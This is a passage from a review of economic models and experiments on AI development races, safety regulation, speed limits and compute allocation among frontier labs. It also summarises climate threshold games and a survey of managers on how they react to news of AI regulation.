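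Suppose that ignoring safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, and that the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. The firms are then collectively better off if they all ignore safety, unless the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

But a careless firm also reaches the prize before a careful one and takes all of it. Against an even mix of careful and careless competitors, it earns 4.5 times as much as a careful firm would, provided it has no setback. Firms therefore imitate careless competitors unless the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, firms are careless although all of them would be better off if all were careful, so regulation helps them. Above 78%, they are careful without regulation. Below 33%, a rule that enforces care slows development that would have benefited them. With more firms, regulation helps over a wider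 range of probabilities, since at least one firm is more likely to be careless and win.

These percentages are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the firms in the race, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable if the developers gain enough from speed. They find the same boundaries for a short race when competitors share the damage, but the measure still excludes harm to anyone outside the race. If an AI accident could kill bystanders, a government should intervene at a far lower probability of disaster.

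The model is more useful on detection. A firm that the authorities catch ignoring safety loses its income for that stage of development. In a long race, where such income is most of what firms earn, detection is a strong deterrent, and firms may even become more careful than is good for them. In a short race for a large prize, detection hardly matters, because even the income from every later stage is trivial beside the prize, and losing it doesn't change the outcome. A fine based on a lab's current sales may likewise fail if the lab believes it is about to win a decisive lead. In the payoff table, the gain from carelessness is then far larger than 1, and f must grow with it.

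To intervene only where it would help, a regulator would need to know the risk in advance, and for a new technology it usually doesn't. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting two competitors choose before the race whether to commit to being careful. If both commit and one cheats, the other firm or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A firm that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

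This arrangement produces the best outcome for the firms in almost every case. When the risk is low, firms that openly refuse to commit come to dominate, and nobody stops them. At moderate risk, the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the promise and punish firms that break theirs. Such a firm is careless against anyone who won't commit, so a competitor gains no lead over it by refusing. When the risk is high, firms are careful without any commitment. By contrast, an institution that punishes every careless firm, even those that made no promise, suppresses risk-taking even where the firms would benefit from it.

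Voluntary commitments work in this model because firms that break them are punished. Han and colleagues find that when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms pledge to be careful and then break their word. The White House Accord has no penalties, so these results give little reason to expect it to hold by itself. Its signatories may still keep their promises in order to protect their reputations, and Han and colleagues suggest reputation as one way to make punishment effective.

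### A floor in the wrong place

Frontier labs also sell their models to companies that adapt them for particular uses, such as medical screening. A law may set a safety standard for the lab, the adapting company, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a clear and fully enforced rule can reduce safety if it applies only to the adapting company.

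In their simplest model, an upstream developer first brings a technology to safety level β0. A downstream firm then raises it to β1. The final product earns revenue rβ1, so safer products sell for more. The developer gets a share δ of this revenue and the downstream firm gets the rest. Their profits are:

- upstream developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²
- downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a firm does more of it. Let r be 2, δ be 0.5 and both cost parameters be 1. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 to the product's safety, for a total of 1.0, and each earns 0.75.

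Now suppose that the law requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, which the product already exceeds. The developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.9 even if it starts from nothing, so the developer stops investing and safety falls to 0.9. The developer's profit rises to 0.90, while the downstream firm makes the whole investment and keeps only 0.09.

| Safety floor | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
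|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 downstream only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 downstream only | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 upstream and 1.2 downstream | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, a downstream floor below 0.75 has no effect, one between 0.75 and 1.0 reduces safety, and one above 1.0 increases it. With a floor of 1.2, the developer does just enough to keep the downstream firm in business and takes nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream floor reduces safety in every version of this model in which the firms share revenue.

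Certainty about enforcement makes this problem worse. Suppose the developer must invest before it knows whether the regulator will enforce the 0.9 floor, and the downstream firm invests after both know. If the developer thinks the probability of enforcement is below 40%, it invests as if there were no rule. Above 40%, it relies on the rule and invests less, and its investment keeps falling as it becomes surer of enforcement.

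The last row of the table shows why firms might want regulation. With floors of 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the downstream firm, the product is safer than without regulation and both firms earn more. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to do the extra work. Once the developer had invested 0.6, the downstream firm would earn 0.85 by adding only 0.5, instead of 0.84 by adding the 0.6 it had promised. The developer would then earn 0.74, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not invest the 0.6. The floors work as a commitment device because they prevent the downstream firm from adding less than it promised.

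This model describes a supply chain, not rival labs. Its two firms share the revenue from one product, so each benefits directly from the other's safety work, whereas a lab may gain when a competitor's product is worse. The commitment argument also applies to rivals, as in the payoff table. The backfiring result occurs only if one firm can leave its safety work to another, which labs that build separate models mostly can't do.

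Backfiring may also be less common than the theorem suggests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Each business pays for the accidents its chatbot causes. In this model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. If the provider does more safety work, the businesses do less, but the total doesn't fall. One difference is that the provider negotiates fees with the businesses after making its model safer, so it can charge them for the improvement, whereas Laufer's developer agrees on its share of the revenue beforehand.

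Tsoy also finds that competition can be good for safety. Each business has a reason to prevent accidents because lower costs help it take customers from the others. Together, the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, since it captures only part of the benefit its safety work brings to its customers. Very strict rules could cut profits so far that businesses stopped using the model or the provider left the market.

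But the businesses in Tsoy's model don't gain by being first, and the paper leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. Its encouraging view of competition applies to errors that cost a company money, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, much more than to a race between labs whose worst accidents would mostly harm other people.

### Why a firm might welcome a standard

Outside AI, economists have long studied how minimum quality standards change competition. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, finds that a standard can lead even firms that already meet it to improve their products. In this model, firms choose a quality and then compete on price. A standard forces the makers of the worst products to improve them, which narrows the quality gap and makes firms compete harder on price. The makers of the best products raise their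 quality further to stand out, but this only partly offsets the added competition, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers gain.

A leader also exceeded the floor in the race between two labs, but there the floor reduced the pressure from its rival, so the leader could choose more safety, whereas in Ronnen's market the pressure increases and the leader responds by improving quality.

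For this to make AI safer, customers must be able to recognise safety and be willing to pay for it. If they can judge a model's abilities better than its safety, a leading lab may try to stand out by building a more capable model. A common safety floor could then lead labs to compete more on speed. Labs could therefore take more care and still race faster, though Ronnen doesn't consider this case and the size of the shift is uncertain.

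The benefits also depend on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000), firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and a mild standard always reduces total welfare. Frontier labs set prices, but their chip orders also limit how much they can sell, so it isn't clear which model fits them better. Neither result includes the harm that an unsafe product does to people who don't buy it, which is the main reason for a safety standard in AI. Ronnen notes that such wider effects would strengthen the case for a standard.

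A firm may also want a standard because it hurts competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to profit later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if none of them leaves, because they sell less and the market price rises. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

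The strategy can work even if the standard also raises the dominant firm's costs. Suppose a rule adds 1 to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and 4 to its smaller rivals' cost of supplying one more unit. If the rivals cut back and the price rises by 2, the dominant firm earns 1 more on each unit it was already selling. But if customers can easily do without the product, the price may rise by less than 1, in which case the rule hurts the dominant firm too.

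A frontier lab's compliance costs are probably largely fixed, since a security team or a set of dangerous-capability tests costs about the same however many customers the lab has. Such costs may not change the price of an extra query, but they can keep small firms out of the market. Accusations of regulatory capture against the largest labs are based on this effect. California's SB 53 limits this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

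Both motives would lead a large lab to ask for a lasting rule that binds all its serious rivals. The lab may want such a rule so that it can be careful without falling behind, or because the rule would burden those rivals. Salop and Scheffman observe that a strategy of raising rivals' costs is more credible when it is hard to reverse. A lab's support for a clear, durable and universal standard is therefore weak evidence of its motive. Its view of who should pay may be better evidence. A lab that wants only the assurance that others will be careful has no reason to object if the government pays for small developers' tests, whereas a lab that hopes to raise rivals' costs would lose its advantage.

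## Models of speed limits and the value of a fixed rule

A safety floor limits how careless a lab may be, but a lab that meets it can still advance as fast as it likes. In 2026 economists published several models in which labs choose their speed and a government can limit it. In these models, some clear rules slow the race and others leave it unchanged. Some can also be used to compare a rule fixed in advance with one that responds to new evidence.

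### Three reasons to go fast

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Their safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A lab that advances slowly therefore has more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger from the models it already has.

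Let V be the reduction in danger from one more month of delay, where danger means the monthly hazard of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. V shrinks as labs slow down, and they stop slowing once V no longer exceeds what a month of delay costs them. Gan finds the stopping point in three situations:

- a common rule sets one speed for all labs, to maximize their joint payoff: V = r
- labs choose their own speed, but speed doesn't affect who wins the commercial prize: V = Nr
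- labs choose their own speed and compete for the prize: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The discount rate r is the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. With N labs, each bears only 1/N of the loss its own speed may cause, so r becomes Nr. In the last term, π is the prize as a share of the industry's future value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning.

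Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075. This value of κ means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The three stopping points are then 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.25% a month, so racing labs accept a month of delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much danger as they would require under a common rule.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
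|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to produce a race that fast, but not whether it is that strong. If κ were half as large, racing labs would spend only 8% on research and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

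Even within the scenario, how much the contest contributes to the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the labs already take into account all the harm they cause closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the harm that falls on others becomes the larger cause of the gap.

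The calibration fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads labs to devote half their computing power to research, and Gan cites forecasts with medians from 9 to 18 months. The ranking of the three situations is more robust than the numerical results, but it also holds only if delay yields enough safety knowledge. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

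### Rules that leave speed alone

The White House Accord doesn't limit capability research, so it changes none of the terms in the racing equation. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Turning the accord's commitments into law would make them binding and more durable, but labs would still choose their own speed.

The Accord's audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset some of this reduction by raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, while real labs need that revenue to pay for their chips.

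If only one lab slowed to the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals would cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the industry would get 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

In principle, openness could replace a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would share a single frontier. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so the labs would choose on their own the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

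### When labs can pace themselves

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms can't see each other's progress clearly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, and while the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

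Suppose that a lab racing at full speed raises its own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. If both race, both grow by 10% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so if both labs keep to the safe pace, they grow by 5% a year and face no danger. Racing beyond the threshold brings a constant annual risk of disaster, and the outcome depends on its size:

- Below 5%, both labs earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so no promise to pace will last.
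- From 5% to 15%, racing and pacing are both stable. Both labs prefer pacing, but a lab that expects its rival to race anyway would lose 15 points of growth by keeping to the safe pace, so it races too.
- Above 15%, racing is no longer stable, because a lab in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Regulatory certainty could matter most in the middle range, where, as in the assurance game, a clear rule might slow both labs with little enforcement. Below 5%, a clear rule without penalties would achieve nothing. The public might still want an enforced rule there, because the labs in this model count only their own lost profits.

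Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two boundaries would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because the labs would give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. But restraint has to begin before the frontier is too far above the threshold. Beyond that point, the leader would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing, even if it would have kept to the safe pace from an earlier start.

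Pacing also becomes harder if labs can hide their progress. A lab that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. If the labs in the example discount the future at 15% a year and the annual risk is 6%, pacing lasts only if each sees the other's internal capabilities within about a year. That limit falls to six months if the risk is 5.5% and rises to almost six years if it is 10%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

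Visibility could increase risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the model's labs cannot react to a rival that cheats. Real frontier labs can react, so the case for visibility looks stronger for them, at least when they have something to agree on.

### How the number of labs matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), matches Tan's in that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

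Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but they can reduce risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and increase it when the number is above. When there are few firms, each can use more computing power to improve both speed and safety. A government that only restricted chips might therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about competition in which each new lab brings its own computing power instead of drawing on a fixed pool. In the scenario, two labs spend 11% on research and face a 53% risk, while four spend 95% and face 81%. The rise in each lab's speed depends on Gan's assumption that adding a lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at a given speed. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as an existing one, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises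 in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

The two models disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a small slowdown by one has this effect only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would have without winning it. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Nobody knows the size of the prize that precisely, so a government could not count on one lab's slowdown to slow the others.

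Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experience, and that too few firms may then enter. Premature deployment becomes more likely when firms use similar technology, which is largely true of the frontier labs.

### A fixed rule or one that adapts

A government would have to write a speed limit before anyone knows how much protection safety research can provide. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several ways to write one. A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and labs slow down whenever they would exceed it. In the paper's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, by 25 months if it works half as well, and by 52 months if it works a quarter as well. A rule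 that fixes how labs divide their computing power leads to the same dates in all three cases, but the risk of catastrophe varies.

Both rules can be clear, but they give labs certainty about different things. Under a ceiling, a lab knows the standard but not when it can release its next model or how many chips it will need by then. Under fixed shares, it can plan for both, but the public bears the uncertainty instead. A lab that asks for predictable rules could mean either kind of certainty.

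Gan tests the rules under ten assumptions about safety research, with a 75% risk of catastrophe if labs go at full speed:

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause in capability research, with its computing power moved to safety | 21 to 68 lower |
| Risk ceiling | from 74 lower to 24 higher |
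| Capability research may use only older AI models | from 36 lower to 12 higher |

The last two can backfire because they delay labs mostly towards the end of the takeoff. By then the models in use are already dangerous, and new knowledge can prevent little of the remaining danger. A ceiling also requires outside assessors to estimate the monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet do reliably. Shares of computing power are easier to check, although inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

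Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how much a regulator loses by committing to constant shares of compute. The regulator doesn't know which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true, and it may reduce services to customers only by a set amount. It chooses the shares that minimize the largest possible increase in the probability of catastrophe, compared with the constant shares it would have chosen had it known which description was true.

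In ten of the 13 cases, safety work doesn't advance capabilities, and committing early loses at most 0.28 percentage points. The regulator knows beforehand how much delay and lost service each set of shares will cause, and nearly the same shares are best whether safety research turns out strong or weak. In the other three cases, safety work also advances capabilities. The worst mistake then loses 5.9 points when the regulator can take little from customers, and between 7.2 and 10.7 points when Gan varies the model's other assumptions. Safety work of this kind causes less delay than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have demanded more.

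Finding out whether safety work advances capabilities would remove the whole 5.9-point mistake, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This favours a fixed rule with one announced reason for revising it, which would be easier for labs to plan around than a general power of review.

A rule fixed in advance can also change as capabilities grow. With the best constant shares of computing power for safety, paid for by customers, the risk of catastrophe is 57.7%. A two-stage rule that takes no more from customers reduces this to 52.1%. It requires labs to devote 25.8% of their computing power to safety until they are 30% of the way up Gan's capability scale, and 5% after that. Labs could plan for this rule almost as easily as for a constant one, provided that everyone agreed when they had reached the milestone.

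These results show little about how safe the rule would be. If the danger continued after the takeoff, the same constant shares would leave a 99% risk of catastrophe, and even a better-informed regulator could hardly lower that risk using constant shares. Gan also varies how safety research works but holds the danger of unprotected AI fixed. A government has more reason to adapt if it might discover that AI is far more dangerous than it thought. Gan cites a model by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when it is unclear how people will learn about a technology's dangers.

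An adaptive rule can still be predictable if the law states in advance what evidence will change it and by how much. A risk ceiling works this way, but a rule that an official can tighten at their discretion does not. Neither of Gan's two papers measures how such certainty would affect investment, because in both, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the government does.

### The unbound rival and the budget of delay

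Any speed limit faces the objection that rivals it does not bind will keep going. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem among countries, which may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting similar measures.

Gan treats a country's lead as a limit on how long a rule can delay its labs. Let t₀(F) be the date when the labs would reach capability F at full speed, and t(F) the date when they reach it under the rule. The country stays ahead if t(F) − t₀(F) ≤ L for every F, where L is the longest delay, in months, that its lead allows. The condition covers every level of capability because a rival could overtake the labs partway and stay ahead.

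Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The project estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing, presumably because the rival advances more slowly. These estimates are judgments about countries, and they don't distinguish Chinese labs that keep their models private from developers anywhere that publish model weights. A rule that covered only some American labs could slow them far less before rivals caught up, since the leading labs have repeatedly overtaken one another.

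The size of the budget limits what a government can promise. In the scenario, the final model without any protection would be 57 times as dangerous as allowed under a ceiling of roughly 1.6% a month per company. Even if labs put all their computing power into safety research, they would need 17.2 months to bring the model below the ceiling. Development normally takes 18 months and may take 18 + L, so safety research must be at least 17.2/(18 + L) times as productive as Gan assumes. This minimum is 0.57 with a lead (L) of 12 months, 0.72 with a lead of six months, and 0.96 with no lead.

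How labs use the time matters at least as much. A common rule that spends the whole year on doing less capability research leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, leaves a 15% risk. The most extreme plan cuts the risk to 2% by having labs put all their computing power into safety research for a year. They then have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat their original development path with an eighth of it instead of half. This plan leaves no computing power for customers for 30 months, which no company could survive without outside money. A milder version keeps 39% of computing power for customers after seven and a half months of safety work, and leaves an 8% risk.

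The best time to pause also depends on assumptions. In the main scenario, a month of pause does the most good at the start, and a pause after month 15.9 increases the danger if safety research is at its usual level. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what labs learn early becomes useless, a year-long pause works best when it starts at about month nine.

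One reply to the objection is that the budget may be larger than it looks. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. If so, a leader that slowed down would also slow its followers. This is plausible for rivals that copy published methods or learn from released models, but less so for a rival that can make the next advance by itself.

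A second reply is that falling behind may do less harm than the objection assumes. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argues that racing would itself increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability. It proposes international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence instead. If second place is tolerable, a country can accept a rule that delays it by more than its lead.

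The unbound rival may also have its own reasons to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think the results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* might apply to the United States and China. If they do, two governments that feared a disaster enough could slow down without a treaty, as long as each could see what the other was building. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that pausing can be a country's best choice even against a rival that races. If the losing country's AI can also cause a disaster, each country adds to its own danger by racing, whether or not it wins. But a government will reach that conclusion only if it believes the danger is high, and one that thinks the danger is small will see its rival's pause as a chance to take the lead.

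## Experiments on racing, thresholds and regulation

In the models of AI races, labs work out their best response to rivals and penalties. Experiments can test whether people do this when their own money is at stake. No published experiment appears to have varied how certain a rule is in an AI race, so the closest evidence comes from a racing game, games about avoiding a shared disaster, and a survey of managers.

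### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. When it ended, the player ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

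Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a player who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected choices to reflect people's willingness to take risks, as measured by a set of gambles, but found no link. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. That gap may partly reflect nationality, since South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.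 In regressions that account for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk has no significant effect.

The payoffs may explain why even a 90% maximum deterred so few people. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize and can expect 99 points, after allowing for the 10% risk of a setback. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only 7 points. A small advantage in speed is worth so much that each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

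Every player knew exactly how the risk worked, so the experiment tests stringency more than certainty. It suggests that a clear and severe penalty may have little effect when a narrow lead wins everything.

The best-known findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, when a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

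The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out players' first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant. The coefficient also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move. In simpler regressions that average over these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

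The estimated response to rivals also depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect these differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal. They still recommend reducing competitive pressure, which is sensible advice, but the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to recklessness because every participant had a rival.

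If people do copy their rivals, they are behaving as they would in an assurance game, so a rule that visibly bound both players might have more effect than its penalty alone would.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, along with versions for three to five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move than people's did.

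Adding players had no consistent effect on how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe. It did so in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is only weak evidence against the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

The prompt's description of the company's executive mattered far more. Changing it from very cautious to very risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a larger simulation in which language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator, also has to describe its companies. Its prompts describe one fictional lab as wanting to show that safety-first development can be profitable. If that lab spends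 heavily on safety, the description alone may explain why.

Pham and colleagues also found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Current frontier models would surely do better, but even a model that understood the game perfectly would have no investors to satisfy and no staff who might leave for a competitor. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that simulated markets produced different prices when only the trading rules changed, but it warns against treating such results as measurements of human behaviour. Language models are probably most useful here for piloting an experiment cheaply before paying human participants.

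### Why a known danger line changes the game

Research on climate negotiations offers much stronger evidence about certainty. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave 400 students in Germany money to buy poker chips for a common pool. The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15.

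When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, all 20 groups failed, contributing about 78 chips on average. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

The students could make non-binding pledges before they paid. When they knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, more than three-quarters contributed less.

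When the threshold is known, each student's contribution can decide whether the group reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine students buy 15 each, for a total of 135. The tenth can either spend €6 on the last 15 chips or lose €15, so contributing is in that student's own interest as well as the group's. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range cuts the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05 return, far less than the €1 the chip costs. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the students face a collective action problem.

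By the same reasoning, cooperation should become possible once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found a sharp change in cooperation close to that point.

| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
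| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Reducing uncertainty by 80%, from a range of 100 chips to one of 20, therefore achieved nothing.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether reducing uncertainty about a threshold partway through a game helps groups reach it. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% contributed at least $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the true range was $108 to $132, and 70% of them reached $120. They contributed significantly more in the second half than groups that stayed uncertain, but with only ten groups in each condition,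 the difference in success rates could be chance. Among groups that were instead given a wider range of $84 to $156, the success rate was only 40%.

### Scientific lines and legal lines

These experiments concern thresholds set by nature, so they don't show that a precise law would make labs cooperate in the same way. When a natural threshold is known, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". But a lab that crosses a legal threshold, such as California's 10^26 computing operations, suffers only if the state enforces the duties that follow.

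A natural disaster also hits everyone, which gives each player a reason to make up a shortfall, whereas a fine deters each lab separately because it falls only on the offender. A legislature can change a threshold it has set, so a lab may spend money on lobbying instead of compliance. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because one chosen by politicians would not have been credible.

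Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, or whether there is a single such level. The labs are like the students who were told that the threshold was "between 100 and 200", and a law with a precise threshold does not remove their uncertainty about the danger. Better safety research might narrow the range, but the experiments suggest that narrowing it modestly would not be enough to produce voluntary restraint. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

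Governments can create the missing incentive. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. This gave each country a selfish reason to join, provided that the others did. A similar rule for AI might bar labs that refuse a common standard from a large market. The rule would need to be clear, but it would work by making refusal expensive.

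### How managers react to news of regulation

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 US managers in healthcare, transport and retail. Each manager read a randomly chosen short text about AI and then reported their company's plans. Some texts described a proposed general law on AI, the approach of the industry's own regulator, or how existing law already applied to AI. A control text did not mention regulation.

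Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes, a drop of about 16%. Planned use did not fall significantly among those who read about their own regulator. A reminder of existing law, such as liability for negligence, reduced planned use at least as much as reading about the general law did. Lee and colleagues attribute the reminder's effect to uncertainty about how courts would apply old laws to AI, and suggest that clearer rules might encourage firms that have not yet adopted AI to do so.

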